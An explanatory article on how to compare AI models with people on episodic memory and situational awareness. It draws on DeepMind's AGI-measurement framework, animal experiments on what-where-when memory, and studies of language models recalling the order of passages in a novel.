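# Measuring whether AI models match humans on episodic memory and situational awareness

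## What a comparison between models and people requires

Episodic memory is memory for particular events, including what happened, where, when and in what order. An example is remembering that you burned the rice last Tuesday because the phone rang. Knowing that rice burns is semantic memory, which is memory for facts without the occasion on which you learned them. Researchers use "situational awareness" in two senses. The older sense is noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In AI safety, the term often means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including that it is a model, how it came to be one and what people are doing with it now.

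Researchers test episodic memory and situational awareness in large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and in the assistants that companies build on them. Comparing a model's score with a person's requires some care because a model can store a record of an event in places that have no exact equivalent in the human brain, and because test scores measure capacities only indirectly in both models and people.

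### Where a model can hold an event

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that her train broke down outside Lyon, and on Friday asks it where she got stuck. The answer could come from the model's weights, its context window, or an external memory store. The weights are the numbers set during training. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, so Monday's conversation leaves no trace in them unless the developer trains the model again. The context window is the text or other input that the model can attend to while producing an answer. If Monday's messages are still in it on Friday, the model has them word for word. An external memory store is a set of records outside the model, from which software fetches entries back into the context window.

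*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a paper on memory for AI agents, which are models that act in an environment and get feedback from it. It describes how information could move between the context window, an external store and the model's weights. Encoding copies material from a crowded context window into the external store, and retrieval brings it back when a task needs it. Consolidation incorporates the stored episodes into the weights, where they can become general knowledge and skills. Pink and colleagues want an agent's memory to have five properties. It should last as long as the interaction does, and the agent should be able to answer questions about its contents and reason with them. Each memory should form from a single exposure, be specific to one occasion, and include context such as when, where and why the event happened.

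No method that they reviewed in early 2025 had all five. The table gives their verdicts on ways of extending each place of storage.

| Place of storage | Lasts | Open to questions and reasoning | Forms after one exposure | Specific to one occasion | Keeps when, where and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| External memory store | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no, or unclear |
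| Weights | yes | yes, or unclear | no | depends on the method | no |

A researcher who pastes a story into the context window and asks about it straight away is therefore testing the one form of memory that does well on everything except how long it lasts. Once the text has left the window, the model has no access to the story unless an external store kept a copy.

Whether a copy exists depends on the harness, the software that turns a model into a working system, including its tools, instructions and memory store. In the Lyon example, the harness determines whether Monday's message is stored, how the stored note is worded, and whether the right note is retrieved on Friday. If the note reads "user had train trouble", it omits the place, and a better model would not recover it.

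### The vocabulary of measurement

A driving test has most of the parts needed to compare models with people. The construct is the capacity the test is meant to measure, in this case safe driving. An examiner can't observe safe driving in general, so the licensing authority chooses an observable task, such as driving for forty minutes on public roads, and a scoring rule, such as counting faults. This choice is the operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the fault count reflects safe driving rather than something else, such as staying calm next to an examiner.

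Suppose we want to know whether a self-driving car drives as well as people do. The car's fault count means little until people have driven the same route under the same rules, which gives us a human baseline. If the developers had trained the car on that route, a faultless run would be much weaker evidence that it drives well. The equivalent problem for a language model is contamination, which means that its training data contains test items or their answers. If nearly everyone finishes without a fault, including the car, the test has a ceiling effect, which means that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a competent novice from an expert.

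Tests built for people produce ceiling effects, and floor effects at the bottom of the scale, when models take them. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, an intelligence test for adults, for models that accept images as well as text. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, and consistently below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. Such scores show that a model is far from the typical person, but they give little indication of how far, or of whether the next model has improved. The researchers then built tests whose difficulty rises well beyond human limits.

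A badly chosen baseline can do similar damage. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* discusses a set of games that score players on how efficiently they use their actions. The original baseline was the second-best human player's performance, which was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. ARC Prize has since made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional performances.

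### Google DeepMind's protocol

The fullest current proposal for making such a comparison properly is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It aims to track how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, which it treats as the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

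Their protocol starts with a broad set of tasks, each targeting a specific ability so that a low score points to a specific weakness. The test items should be kept private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. They should also vary in format, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

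Next, people take the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree in the United States. A wide sample captures the range of human ability, but they restrict it to educated adults because they expect AI systems to do real-world work, which calls for abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling.

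The last step places each system among the human scores by the percentage of people it outscores. A system that beats 640 out of 1,000 participants on memory tasks is at the 64th percentile for memory. Its percentiles for the ten faculties make up its cognitive profile. On this reading, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle in some real settings. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. They prefer that threshold to outscoring the best participant because it is hard to put error bars on a maximum score. Every profile they print is hypothetical, so the framework has not yet produced any results.

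They would attach an uncertainty estimate to each placement, partly because a model can give quite different answers to the same task on different attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a later DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get four related versions of a question right, and do so repeatedly. Asking each question once would have missed most of that gap. The benchmark also follows the advice on private items, with 432 unpublished questions according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

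A rival scheme, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard and adds up ten equally weighted components into one score from 0% to 100%. Burnell and colleagues, citing this scheme as an example, argue that existing efforts do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A single total can also hide a failure in one capacity. A system that failed one component completely could still score 90%, whereas a profile of separate scores would show the failure.

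Percentile placement measures how well a system performs, but not whether it responds the way people do. A system could outscore most people on a memory test and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. *CogGym* (2026) compares the responses of 50 language models with those of people on matched trials from 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model scored 0.59 on a measure of fit to human judgments, where 1 is perfect. The agreement between two halves of the human participants was 0.93.

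### What the ten faculties leave out

In the DeepMind taxonomy, episodic memory is one part of memory, alongside semantic memory, memory for skills, remembering to carry out a plan, and useful forgetting. Burnell and colleagues define it as keeping track of information about specific events, including their sights and sounds, and split it into sensory, temporal and spatial memory. Temporal memory covers the order of events and how they relate in time, while spatial memory covers objects' relative positions, orientation and movement. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists separate memory for sensory detail from memory for the facts of an event, but they combine the two for practical purposes.

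The split is convenient for designing tests, but it omits the ability to combine the separate parts of a memory. A system might do well on separate tests of order, position and appearance without showing that it can tell which object stood where on which occasion. An episodic memory test based on this list would have to test that ability too.

A comparison should also distinguish memory failures from learning failures. Burnell and colleagues define a learning failure as never taking in new information, and a memory failure as taking it in and later losing it. Either could cause a wrong answer about Lyon on Friday. Asking the same question on Monday as well would show which one occurred.

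Situational awareness is not among the ten faculties in either sense, though the detailed list includes parts of it. For awareness of surroundings, perception includes understanding still, moving and auditory scenes, and attention includes being drawn automatically to new stimuli, which the taxonomy describes as crucial for noticing changes that call for a response. Anticipation has no heading of its own, and the nearest entries are planning and causal reasoning.

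The ten faculties overlap less with awareness of one's own circumstances. Metacognition includes a system's knowledge of its own abilities, limitations and behavioural tendencies. It also includes judgments about where information came from, such as a model recognising a sentence as its own earlier output. But none of the ten covers whether a system can tell that it is a model or that somebody is testing it, so a high score on all of them would leave this kind of awareness unmeasured. *AwarenessBench* (2026) measures situational awareness separately and compares models with three groups of people. Of these groups, high-school students did worst on social and situational awareness, which gives some support for using adults as the baseline.

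Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests their protocol needs do not exist yet. They see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are fully public and so open to contamination. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the framework, adds executive functions to the list and invites the public to fill the five gaps through a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The taxonomy covers situational awareness only partly, and much of that coverage falls under two of the five, attention and metacognition. Memory is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that episodic memory has good tests. The areas that Burnell and colleagues name as already well served are problem solving, perception and world knowledge, and world knowledge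 is semantic memory.

The contest also gives an idea of how far everyday practice is from the protocol. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes the entry that won the executive functions prize, a set of turn-based games that some leading models did poorly on. Five people tried the games and found them easy. Five people are enough to show that the games are playable, but far too few to place a model at any percentile.

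### Testing whole systems

The taxonomy defines every ability by what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. Burnell and colleagues take this approach to memory because most research on human memory concerns brain mechanisms, such as short-term and long-term memory, that may be irrelevant to AI systems. They focus instead on how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. On that view, the Friday question about Lyon is a fair memory test wherever the answer comes from.

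Pink and colleagues, by contrast, treat lasting storage as part of what makes a memory episodic. They rate the context window the same as human working memory, which briefly holds a phone number while one dials, on every property. This disagreement matters less in practice if a test varies the delay and the amount of material in between, because a system whose record disappears when the window fills will score badly on either account. If the test allows no delay, the two accounts disagree about what a good score means.

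If a comparison ignores mechanism, it also makes sense to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, rather than the bare model. Burnell and colleagues argue that outsiders often cannot isolate the model, because companies do not disclose how their systems work internally and the components may not be separable. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. They point out that the human brain, too, consists of interconnected modules.

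They acknowledge two problems with letting models use tools. The ability credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also replace the capacity being tested. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its semantic memory. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools as the system.

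That rule is easy to follow for a calculator or a search engine but awkward for episodic memory. A system with a built-in log of its past conversations would have to be compared with people who had kept a diary, and the human scores would then depend heavily on how well participants take and consult notes. Removing the log would mean testing a system that nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues have no general answer to such problems and leave them to the designers of each test.

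## What episodic memory is, and what behaviour can show of it

A person can say where she ate a particular lunch last month, and with whom, either by remembering it or by looking it up in her diary. Whether both count as episodic memory depends on the definition, which has changed a good deal since the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the concept in 1972.

### From dated events to reliving the past

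Tulving first defined episodic memory by the kind of information it stores. He said this was information about "temporally dated episodes or events, and temporal-spatial relations among those events" (quoted in Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). His distinction between episodic and semantic memory suited the laboratories of the time, where psychologists had long tested people's memory for lists of words they had studied. Tulving assumed that these tests measured episodic memory, since a word's appearance on a list is a small event. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), he suspected that his chapter on the distinction had become popular partly because researchers "were pleased to find out what it was that they had been studying".

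Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, recalls admitting in a 1983 book that he had been wrong to think list experiments studied episodic memory. The experiments tested what people had seen, but hardly ever where or when they had seen it. They also ignored what he called recollective experience, a person's conscious awareness of what happened. Experimenters assumed that someone who correctly picks out a word must recollect seeing it on the list. Later research showed that people can give the same correct answer with a full recollection of the earlier occasion or with no awareness of it at all.

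In *Memory and Consciousness*, Tulving (1985) tied each kind of memory to a kind of consciousness. Episodic memory goes with autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness, which he called its necessary correlate. Semantic memory comes with a plainer awareness that something is so. For example, you may know which hospital you were born in without remembering your birth. Tulving's 2002 account of episodic memory adds a sense of self and a sense of subjective time. Together these let a person travel back in her mind and relive an event.

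*Rodents' episodic-like memory*, a 2026 review, still describes episodic memory as the conscious recollection of events one has experienced. But De Brigard argues in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that autonoetic consciousness lacks validity as a construct and that episodic memory does not require it.

The remember/know procedure, based on Tulving's 1985 distinction, tests for the experience of remembering. Participants study a list of words and later pick out the ones they recognise. For each of these, they say whether they remember it, meaning that they can recall something of the moment when it appeared, or merely know that it was on the list. The procedure relies on self-report because only the participant can say which applies. Still, the reports seem to measure something, since they don't simply follow how confident people are, and remembering declines selectively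 in amnesic patients and older adults.

A language model could take the same test and would probably answer fluently, but we would learn much less from its answers. It learned to write from text in which people constantly say that they remember things, so it can produce a convincing "I remember" whether or not it has anything like a memory. Rewording the question would not remove this contamination. Developers also train assistants in how to talk about themselves, and could change the answers from "remember" to "know" without altering what the model retains. Finally, we have reason to assume that other people mean what we do by "remember", because they have the same kind of brain, but we have no such reason with a model.

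Researchers could still check whether a model's "remember" answers come with accurate details of the occasion more often than its "know" answers do. If so, the "remember" answers would be evidence that the model had access to those details, but not that it had relived anything.

### What jays remember about their food

This problem is worse for animal researchers because their subjects can't report anything in words. Many went back to the 1972 definition and looked for behaviour that would show memory for what happened, where and when.

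In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment on scrub jays that Zentall calls a classic. Scrub jays hide food and come back for it. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot, and the birds first learned that worms stored for 124 hours were no longer worth eating. Each bird then hid worms on one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts on the other, 120 hours apart, and returned four hours after the second visit. In one trial the birds hid the worms second, so the worms would still be fresh, and in the other they hid them first, so the worms would have rotted. Before the birds returned, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not find the food by sight or smell. Four in five birds searched the worm side first when the worms would have been fresh, and every bird searched the peanut side first when the worms would have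 rotted.

The jays might simply have forgotten worms faster than peanuts. To test this, Clayton and Dickinson gave a second group fresh worms at every recovery in training, so these birds never learned that worms rot. The birds in this group searched the worm side first after both delays. The groups were small, at most eight birds each, but *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* reports a further study that replicates the findings and addresses other explanations.

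Researchers call this episodic-like memory. *Modelling of What‐Where‐When Everyday Memories in Rats* (Kanakis, Morris and Gobbo, 2025) describes this as the preferred term for animals. It means memory that joins what happened with where and when, and it doesn't imply conscious recollection. Tulving found the jays especially interesting and was happy to call their memory episodic-like. He thought that they learned from past events without being aware of doing so, and that episodic memory proper was probably unique to humans.

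Zentall raises a different doubt, which would apply even if the definition of episodic memory left out consciousness. The jays had learned that the age of a worm matters, so they might keep track of where their worms are and which have gone off, without ever thinking back to the day they buried them. He also points out that knowing what happened, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. Many people know that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but none of them remembers the signing. It is also possible to remember meeting someone vividly and have no idea where or when it was.

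### Questions that an animal could not prepare for

Zentall's preferred test for animals is an unexpected question about an experience they had no reason to memorise. It resembles asking someone what she had for dinner last night. If she always has pizza on Mondays, she can work out the answer without remembering the meal. Most people, though, have to think back, because they don't usually memorise what they eat or expect to be asked about it. In doing so, they often recall who was there and what happened before the meal.

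In one experiment, pigeons learned to report whether they had just received food by pecking a red light if they had and a green light if they had not. They also learned that vertical lines led to food and horizontal lines didn't. The experimenters then presented the red and green lights after the lines for the first time, and the pigeons answered correctly over 66% of the time. On some of these trials the experimenters also switched the outcomes, so that food followed the horizontal lines, and accuracy rose to over 80%. Zentall thinks the surprise made the outcome more memorable. The accuracy on the switched trials also shows that the birds were reporting what had just happened, since a bird relying on what usually followed those lines would have answered wrongly.

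The delay in the pigeon experiments was short, and Zentall accepts that a feeling of familiarity could have contributed to the results. Experiments on rats make familiarity a less likely explanation. *Replay of episodic memories in the rat* (Panoz-Brown, Iyer and colleagues, 2018) showed that rats can remember a stream of episodes and their order. In a later version of the task from the same laboratory, a rat encounters a series of scented lids in one arena, then moves to another and chooses between two of the scents. It gets food for choosing the third from last. The series varies from four to eleven scents, so the rat can't tell which scent will earn food until the series is over.

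In *Replay of incidentally encoded episodic memories in the rat*, Sheridan, Lang and colleagues (2024) turned this into an unexpected question. Their rats learned the odour task and also learned to forage in an eight-arm maze, where unscented lids covered the food. Then, on a single occasion, the experimenters put scented lids in the maze and, after each rat had visited four arms, gave it the choice from the odour task. All nine rats chose the third-from-last scent, which had a one in 512 chance of happening if they were guessing. In a later test with a 15-minute delay, all eight rats also chose correctly.

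The single occasion matters because a trained animal that expects a test can turn what it smells into a plan, such as "pick cinnamon", and carry out the plan later without thinking back to the smell. The rats in the maze had no reason to form such a plan unless they had come to treat every series of odours as a list to be learned. Sheridan and colleagues tested that possibility by giving seven rats one list in the usual arena and a second in an unfamiliar one, then offering them a choice between the third-from-last scents of the two lists. A rat that prepared for a test whenever it met odours should have chosen the scent from the second list, but all seven chose the one from the first.

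That control is not conclusive, because the researchers suggest that the rats may have encoded the second list too, but chosen from the first because they associated the testing arena with the arena where they usually met lists. Another problem is that all the scents came from the same pool of 67, so the rats had probably met some of the maze scents in training. The researchers recommend using separate pools in future.

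### Remembering where the information came from

These experiments left open whether rats know how they acquired what they remember. Siyan Xiong, Jonathon Crystal and colleagues addressed this question in a study published in *Current Biology* in January 2026. According to Indiana University's *What do rats remember?* (2026), the rats smelled two lists of odours, each with its own setting and testing area. In the first two experiments, they learned to pick the third-from-last odour of the list that matched the testing area. In the third, the same two odours appeared in both lists. One was third from last in the first list and the other was third from last in the second, so the right choice depended on where the test took place. In the fourth, the researchers interleaved the lists by moving the rats back and forth between settings, and in the fifth they added a 30-minute break in the middle.

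The rats succeeded in all five, though the university's account gives neither their accuracy nor how many animals took part. The added difficulty rules out some simpler strategies. With a single list, the third-from-last odour is always the same number of odours back, so a rat might choose it by how much its memory of the odour has faded. That strategy fails once odours from another list come in between. Familiarity doesn't help either when the rat has met both odours in both places. But the rats had trained extensively and knew that a test would follow. A rat could have passed by continually keeping track of the last three odours in each setting, although it would have had to remember both sets across the break. The study is strongest when combined with the maze experiment, where no rat could have known that the odours would matter.

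### A ladder of criteria

The definitions and experiments together suggest six criteria, ordered so that each excludes some way of meeting the earlier ones without remembering a particular event.

| Rung | What the system must do | What this excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Report what happened | Guessing, or going by what usually happens | Pigeons reporting whether they had food |
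| Joined what, where and when | Report which thing was where on which occasion | Separate memories of things, places and times | Jays returning to hidden food |
| Order | Put events in sequence | Recognising events without being able to place them | Rats choosing the third-from-last odour |
| Source | Show how or where it got the information | Knowledge that has lost its link to an occasion | Rats telling two interleaved lists apart |
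| Flexible use | Answer an unexpected question, or apply the memory to a new problem | Rehearsal and planned responses | Rats tested on odours from the maze |
| Sense of reliving | Experience the event again | Accurate retrieval without recollection | People who answer "remember" |

The second rung needs its own test because an animal can remember what, where and when separately, without joining them into one memory. Zentall describes pigeons that learned to report what a stimulus was, where it had appeared and how long ago. When they had to report two of these about the same stimulus, their answers did not fit a single integrated memory. Jays did better. Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson (2003) conclude in *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?* that jays form integrated and flexible memories, each specific to one trial.

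The fifth rung also includes using the past to plan. In another experiment that Zentall reviews, jays learned that they would get peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in another. When they could store food the evening before, they put more of each food in the compartment where they would get the other for breakfast.

A genuine episodic memory can lack some of the usual details, as when someone vividly remembers a meeting but not its date or place, so failing one test doesn't prove that a system has no episodic memory. Passing one isn't proof either, because Tulving insisted that episodic memory is a system, not a type of task, and that nearly every memory task draws on several systems at once. Evidence of episodic memory has to come from a set of results that no simpler explanation covers.

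Behaviour can provide such evidence for the first five rungs but not for the sixth because, according to Tulving, behaviour and conscious experience are not necessarily correlated. Crystal, whose laboratory ran the rat experiments, accepts that researchers may not be able to assess subjective experience in animals, and asks instead what an animal with episodic memory could do.

### Four hard cases

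Suppose an amnesic patient knows that he broke his arm at his brother's wedding in Halifax in 1979. He can give the what, where and when, and he can put the wedding before the birth of his daughter. He might do as well as his brother on a questionnaire, so a test of content alone would miss his amnesia. But he knows about the wedding in the same way he knows about the Declaration of Independence. Tulving allows that people can have access to their own past by knowing as well as by remembering. The patient first has trouble at the fourth rung, if he can't tell whether he knows the story from the day itself or from his family. His trouble becomes plain at the fifth, when someone asks who was standing next to him.

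A person reading her diary does well on every question that the diary answers, including questions about order, and she knows the diary is her source. If she has forgotten the day completely, she can't describe the weather unless she wrote it down. If the entry helps her remember the day, she can add details that aren't on the page. A tester can tell these cases apart by asking about something that happened but that she didn't record. The same test suits an AI system with an external memory store, though it will often show only that the store is incomplete.

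*A model quoting its context window.* While the text remains in the window, the model may answer questions about content, order and source, including questions that nobody prepared it for. But unexpected questions are much less informative here than they were with rats. The odours had gone by the time a rat had to choose, so it could only use what it had happened to take in. A model's context window retains everything, important or not. The fairest human comparison is an open-book exam, and the obvious way to make the test harder is to remove the text from the window before asking the questions.

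*A model trained on records of its earlier conversations* can still say that a user's train broke down outside Lyon after the text has gone from its context window. Whatever it retains is in its weights. The difficulty is at the fourth rung, because training on a transcript of somebody else's conversation would change the weights in the same way. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model distinguishes a conversation it took part in from one it merely learned about. In this respect it resembles the amnesic patient whose family has told him about the wedding. The evidence for episodic memory would be stronger if the model could say which conversation the fact came from, and what came before and after, without having been trained on those questions. That looks difficult at present. Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) found in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark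 for Large Language Models* that existing ways of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) were inadequate for putting memories of events into a model.

### Can a language model have episodic memory?

One argument that it can't starts from Tulving's later definition:

1. Episodic memory requires autonoetic consciousness.
2. Language models have no autonoetic consciousness.
3. Therefore language models have no episodic memory.

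De Brigard rejects the first premise. Behavioural tests cannot establish the second, for the same reason they cannot establish it for jays. Someone who accepts Tulving's definition but has no independent theory of which systems are conscious should treat the question as open.

Most AI researchers who deny that models have episodic memory rely on something else, namely how models store and retrieve information. Huet and colleagues say that language models lack a robust mechanism for it, because they can't retain information beyond the context window. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, add a point about retrieval. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

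1. Episodic memory keeps particular events after they are over, and retrieves the relevant ones when something calls for them.
2. A model's weights stay fixed in use, so they keep nothing of the events that happen then.
3. The context window keeps those events only until they drop out of it.
4. Even while they are there, the model attends to the whole text at once and does not select particular episodes.
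5. The model has nowhere else to keep them.
6. Therefore it has no episodic memory.

Huet and colleagues also treat made-up answers as a symptom of the gap, because a model that can't link a statement to an event may produce an answer that is coherent but false. Such answers are weaker evidence than the premises, since people with healthy memories misremember too.

The fifth premise is true of a bare model but not of most assistants, which come with an external store. A functionalist, for whom only what a system can do matters, would therefore test the assistant as a whole and ask which rungs it reaches and after how long. DeepMind's definition leaves mechanism aside, so it also implies testing the whole assistant. Human memory may itself involve looking things up, so we can't rule out that an assistant remembers just because it fetches a note. On one theory that Huet and colleagues describe,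 the hippocampus, a brain structure that episodic memory depends on, stores a compressed index and uses it to reactivate patterns elsewhere in the brain.

However, a limitation of the functional view is that the same test score supports a weaker conclusion about how a language model got the answer than about how a rat did. When a rat passes a memory test, researchers have grounds beyond its score for thinking that it remembers in something like our way, because rats also have a hippocampus and their performance on an earlier version of the odour task depended on it. A language model shares none of this anatomy. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether an assistant will recall the Lyon conversation, but it matters a great deal for predicting where the assistant's memory will fail, because human memory is a poor guide to that.

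The fourth premise depends on how attention works. For each new piece of text, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier piece. The closer the match, the more of that piece's content goes into the result. This resembles recall from a cue, as when a smell reminds someone of a kitchen, and Pink, Saxena and Toneva cite several papers that link attention to models of human episodic memory. The model also uses representations that it formed when it processed the earlier words, rather than the words themselves, so these representations are a little more like memory traces than pages of a diary.

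Pink, Saxena and Toneva still see an important difference, because people recall selected episodes while standard attention covers the entire past in parallel. This may be a matter of degree, since attention can concentrate almost entirely on one passage. Selecting whole episodes also doesn't guarantee better memory. A model they tested that was modified to do this could not put passages from a novel in order, whereas the same model with ordinary attention did about as well as people.

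So the fourth premise is doubtful, but the third still holds, and resemblance at the moment of retrieval doesn't make a memory last. It is unclear how long an episodic memory has to last. Zentall gives the example of someone who finds her keys missing at the front door, retraces her steps and remembers that a phone call distracted her a few minutes earlier. It would be odd to deny that this is episodic memory just because so little time has passed. If a few minutes are enough for her, a model can't be disqualified just because its context window eventually fills up. But the model still has the earlier text in its context window, whereas her phone call is over. A test can remove that difference by clearing Monday's conversation from the window and asking on Friday about a detail that no one would have thought to write down.

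## Tests of memory for the events in a text or video

Books are convenient for comparing memory in models and people. Every reader of a novel encounters the same events in the same order, so researchers know exactly what there was to remember. People already read novels, and many models can now fit a whole one in their context windows.

### Which passage came first?

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, introduced a test that asks only about order. They adapted it from experiments in which psychologists present a series of items to people or animals and later ask which of two came earlier. The Sequence Order Recall Task has four steps:

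1. A person or a model reads a long text.
2. The researchers copy two passages from it, word for word. The passages are the same length and don't overlap.
3. They label the passages A and B at random, so that the labels give nothing away.
4. They ask which passage appeared first in the text.

Pink and colleagues made more than 36,000 pairs of passages, each 20 or 50 words long, from nine books that averaged about 73,000 words. Because the researchers know where each passage came from, they can produce questions and answers from any text without anyone having to annotate it. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

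A model might get some pairs right without remembering the book, either because the book was in its training data or because common sense suggests the order. In a detective story, for instance, the explanation usually comes after the murder. To limit prior exposure, the researchers chose books that had only recently entered the public domain in the United States. They also tested the models before giving them the books, and none scored above 57%. The models succeeded mostly on passages that were very close together or very far apart.

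The researchers then gave the models the text in three ways. In the first, they put an excerpt containing both passages in the context window. Nearly every model scored at least 77% with excerpts of up to 2,500 words, and the best reached 95%. Longer excerpts were harder, and the three models with context windows large enough for 10,000 or 20,000 words scored between 56% and 79% at those lengths.

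In the second experiment, the researchers trained two of the smaller models further on the books and then asked the questions without any of the text in the context window. The models did no better than before. Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current models support semantic memory but not episodic memory, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two models and one training method. The training also cut each book into pieces of 5,000 words labelled with the book's title, so a model may have had little information for answering questions about two passages from different pieces.

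The third method used an external memory store. Software retrieved the two stored chunks of text most similar to the question and put them in the model's context window. Accuracy was between 55% and 67%, partly because the chunks were arranged by similarity rather than by their order in the book. When the software had found the right chunks and put them in book order, one small model scored about 90%, but it only had to read the answer from the retrieved text rather than remember it.

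For a human baseline, Pink and colleagues recruited 155 members of the book website Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of 7.5 days earlier. Participants could not consult the book during the test. They chose correctly 64% of the time with 50-word passages and 56% of the time with 20-word passages. When 50-word passages were more than 25,000 words apart, accuracy rose to 76%.

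The best model's 95% and the readers' 64% are not comparable, because the readers were recalling a whole novel from the week before, while the models were given at most a few pages and could refer to all of the text while answering.

### The same novel for people and models

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, removed one of these differences by giving two models the entire Christie novel. They compared the models with 97 readers, who made 990 judgments about 296 pairs of 50-word passages. All the readers had finished the book within the previous 30 days and correctly answered at least three of four questions about the plot.

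Pink and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have about 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They use language models to study memory because researchers can inspect and alter everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. They picked these two because the whole novel fits into their context windows, their attention covers all of it, and they had similar training. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the experiment helps explain how a model can remember order but doesn't show how well the best current models do it.

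Both the readers and the two models were more accurate when the passages were farther apart. Readers were close to chance when the passages were near each other and clearly better than chance when they were far apart. Both models reached 70% or more for widely separated passages. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance, but the larger model did better than the readers when the passages were between 16,000 and 24,000 words apart.

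The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem. If the 990 judgments were spread evenly over eight ranges of distance, each range would contain about 124, and a human accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The experiment could therefore miss a difference of several points between a model and people.

The follow-up probably doesn't provide independent evidence about people either. In their 2025 paper, Pink, Saxena and Toneva described 990 judgments by 97 readers on 296 pairs as a subset of the 2024 data. These numbers match the follow-up's exactly, so its readers are almost certainly some of the original 155. No second group has confirmed how people's accuracy changes with distance.

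Even if readers and a model both get 65% of pairs right, they may be right about different pairs. Pink and colleagues list better agreement on individual pairs as a goal for future work. They also suggest letting models judge several pairs in one context, as the readers did, instead of using a new context for each pair.

We can infer little about how people and models do the task, even from the effect of distance they share. Anyone who remembers roughly where each passage came in a book will show this effect. A reader who can place a passage only to within 50 pages will often confuse the order of two passages ten pages apart, but rarely of two passages 200 pages apart. A model with equally rough estimates would do the same, however it made them.

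### Scrambling the story

A reader can work out which of two passages came first in at least two ways. They might remember when they read each one, or they might reconstruct the order from the plot, since a character must meet a doctor before she can quarrel with him. Psychologists disagree about how much each method contributes to human memory for order.

To test whether the models relied on the plot, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, which scrambled the story but left the sentences intact. They made four shuffled versions and tested the models on 600 pairs of passages from each. Both models did about as well as on the original and were still more accurate when the passages were further apart, so the models did not depend mainly on the plot.

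The shuffled books also help check for contamination. The Llama models came out after the novel had entered the public domain, and their training data may have included it but is very unlikely to have included these shuffled versions. If the models' scores had depended on training on the novel, shuffling should have lowered them.

The researchers did not run this control on people because they considered it infeasible to collect human data on a full-length shuffled book. Even for the original, they had so much trouble recruiting people to read a long book for an experiment that they looked for people who had already read it. That approach would not work for the shuffled version, because nobody has already read it, and few people would finish 300 pages of a shuffled detective novel.

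This leaves a large gap in the comparison, because readers of the original could have used the plot, their memory of when they read each passage, or both. If their accuracy would fall sharply on a shuffled book, then people and models produce similar scores in different ways. A shuffled short story would be more practical to test, but its passages could not be 20,000 words apart, and people do best at long distances.

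### A time code in one attention head

Because the models did not need the plot, they had to be getting the order from another source, which Pink and colleagues traced to an attention head. A model has many of these heads, and each does its own version of the query-key matching described earlier. As the model processes text, each head stores a list of numbers for every piece of it. If a passage appears again later, the head can match it to the original and retrieve the numbers stored there.

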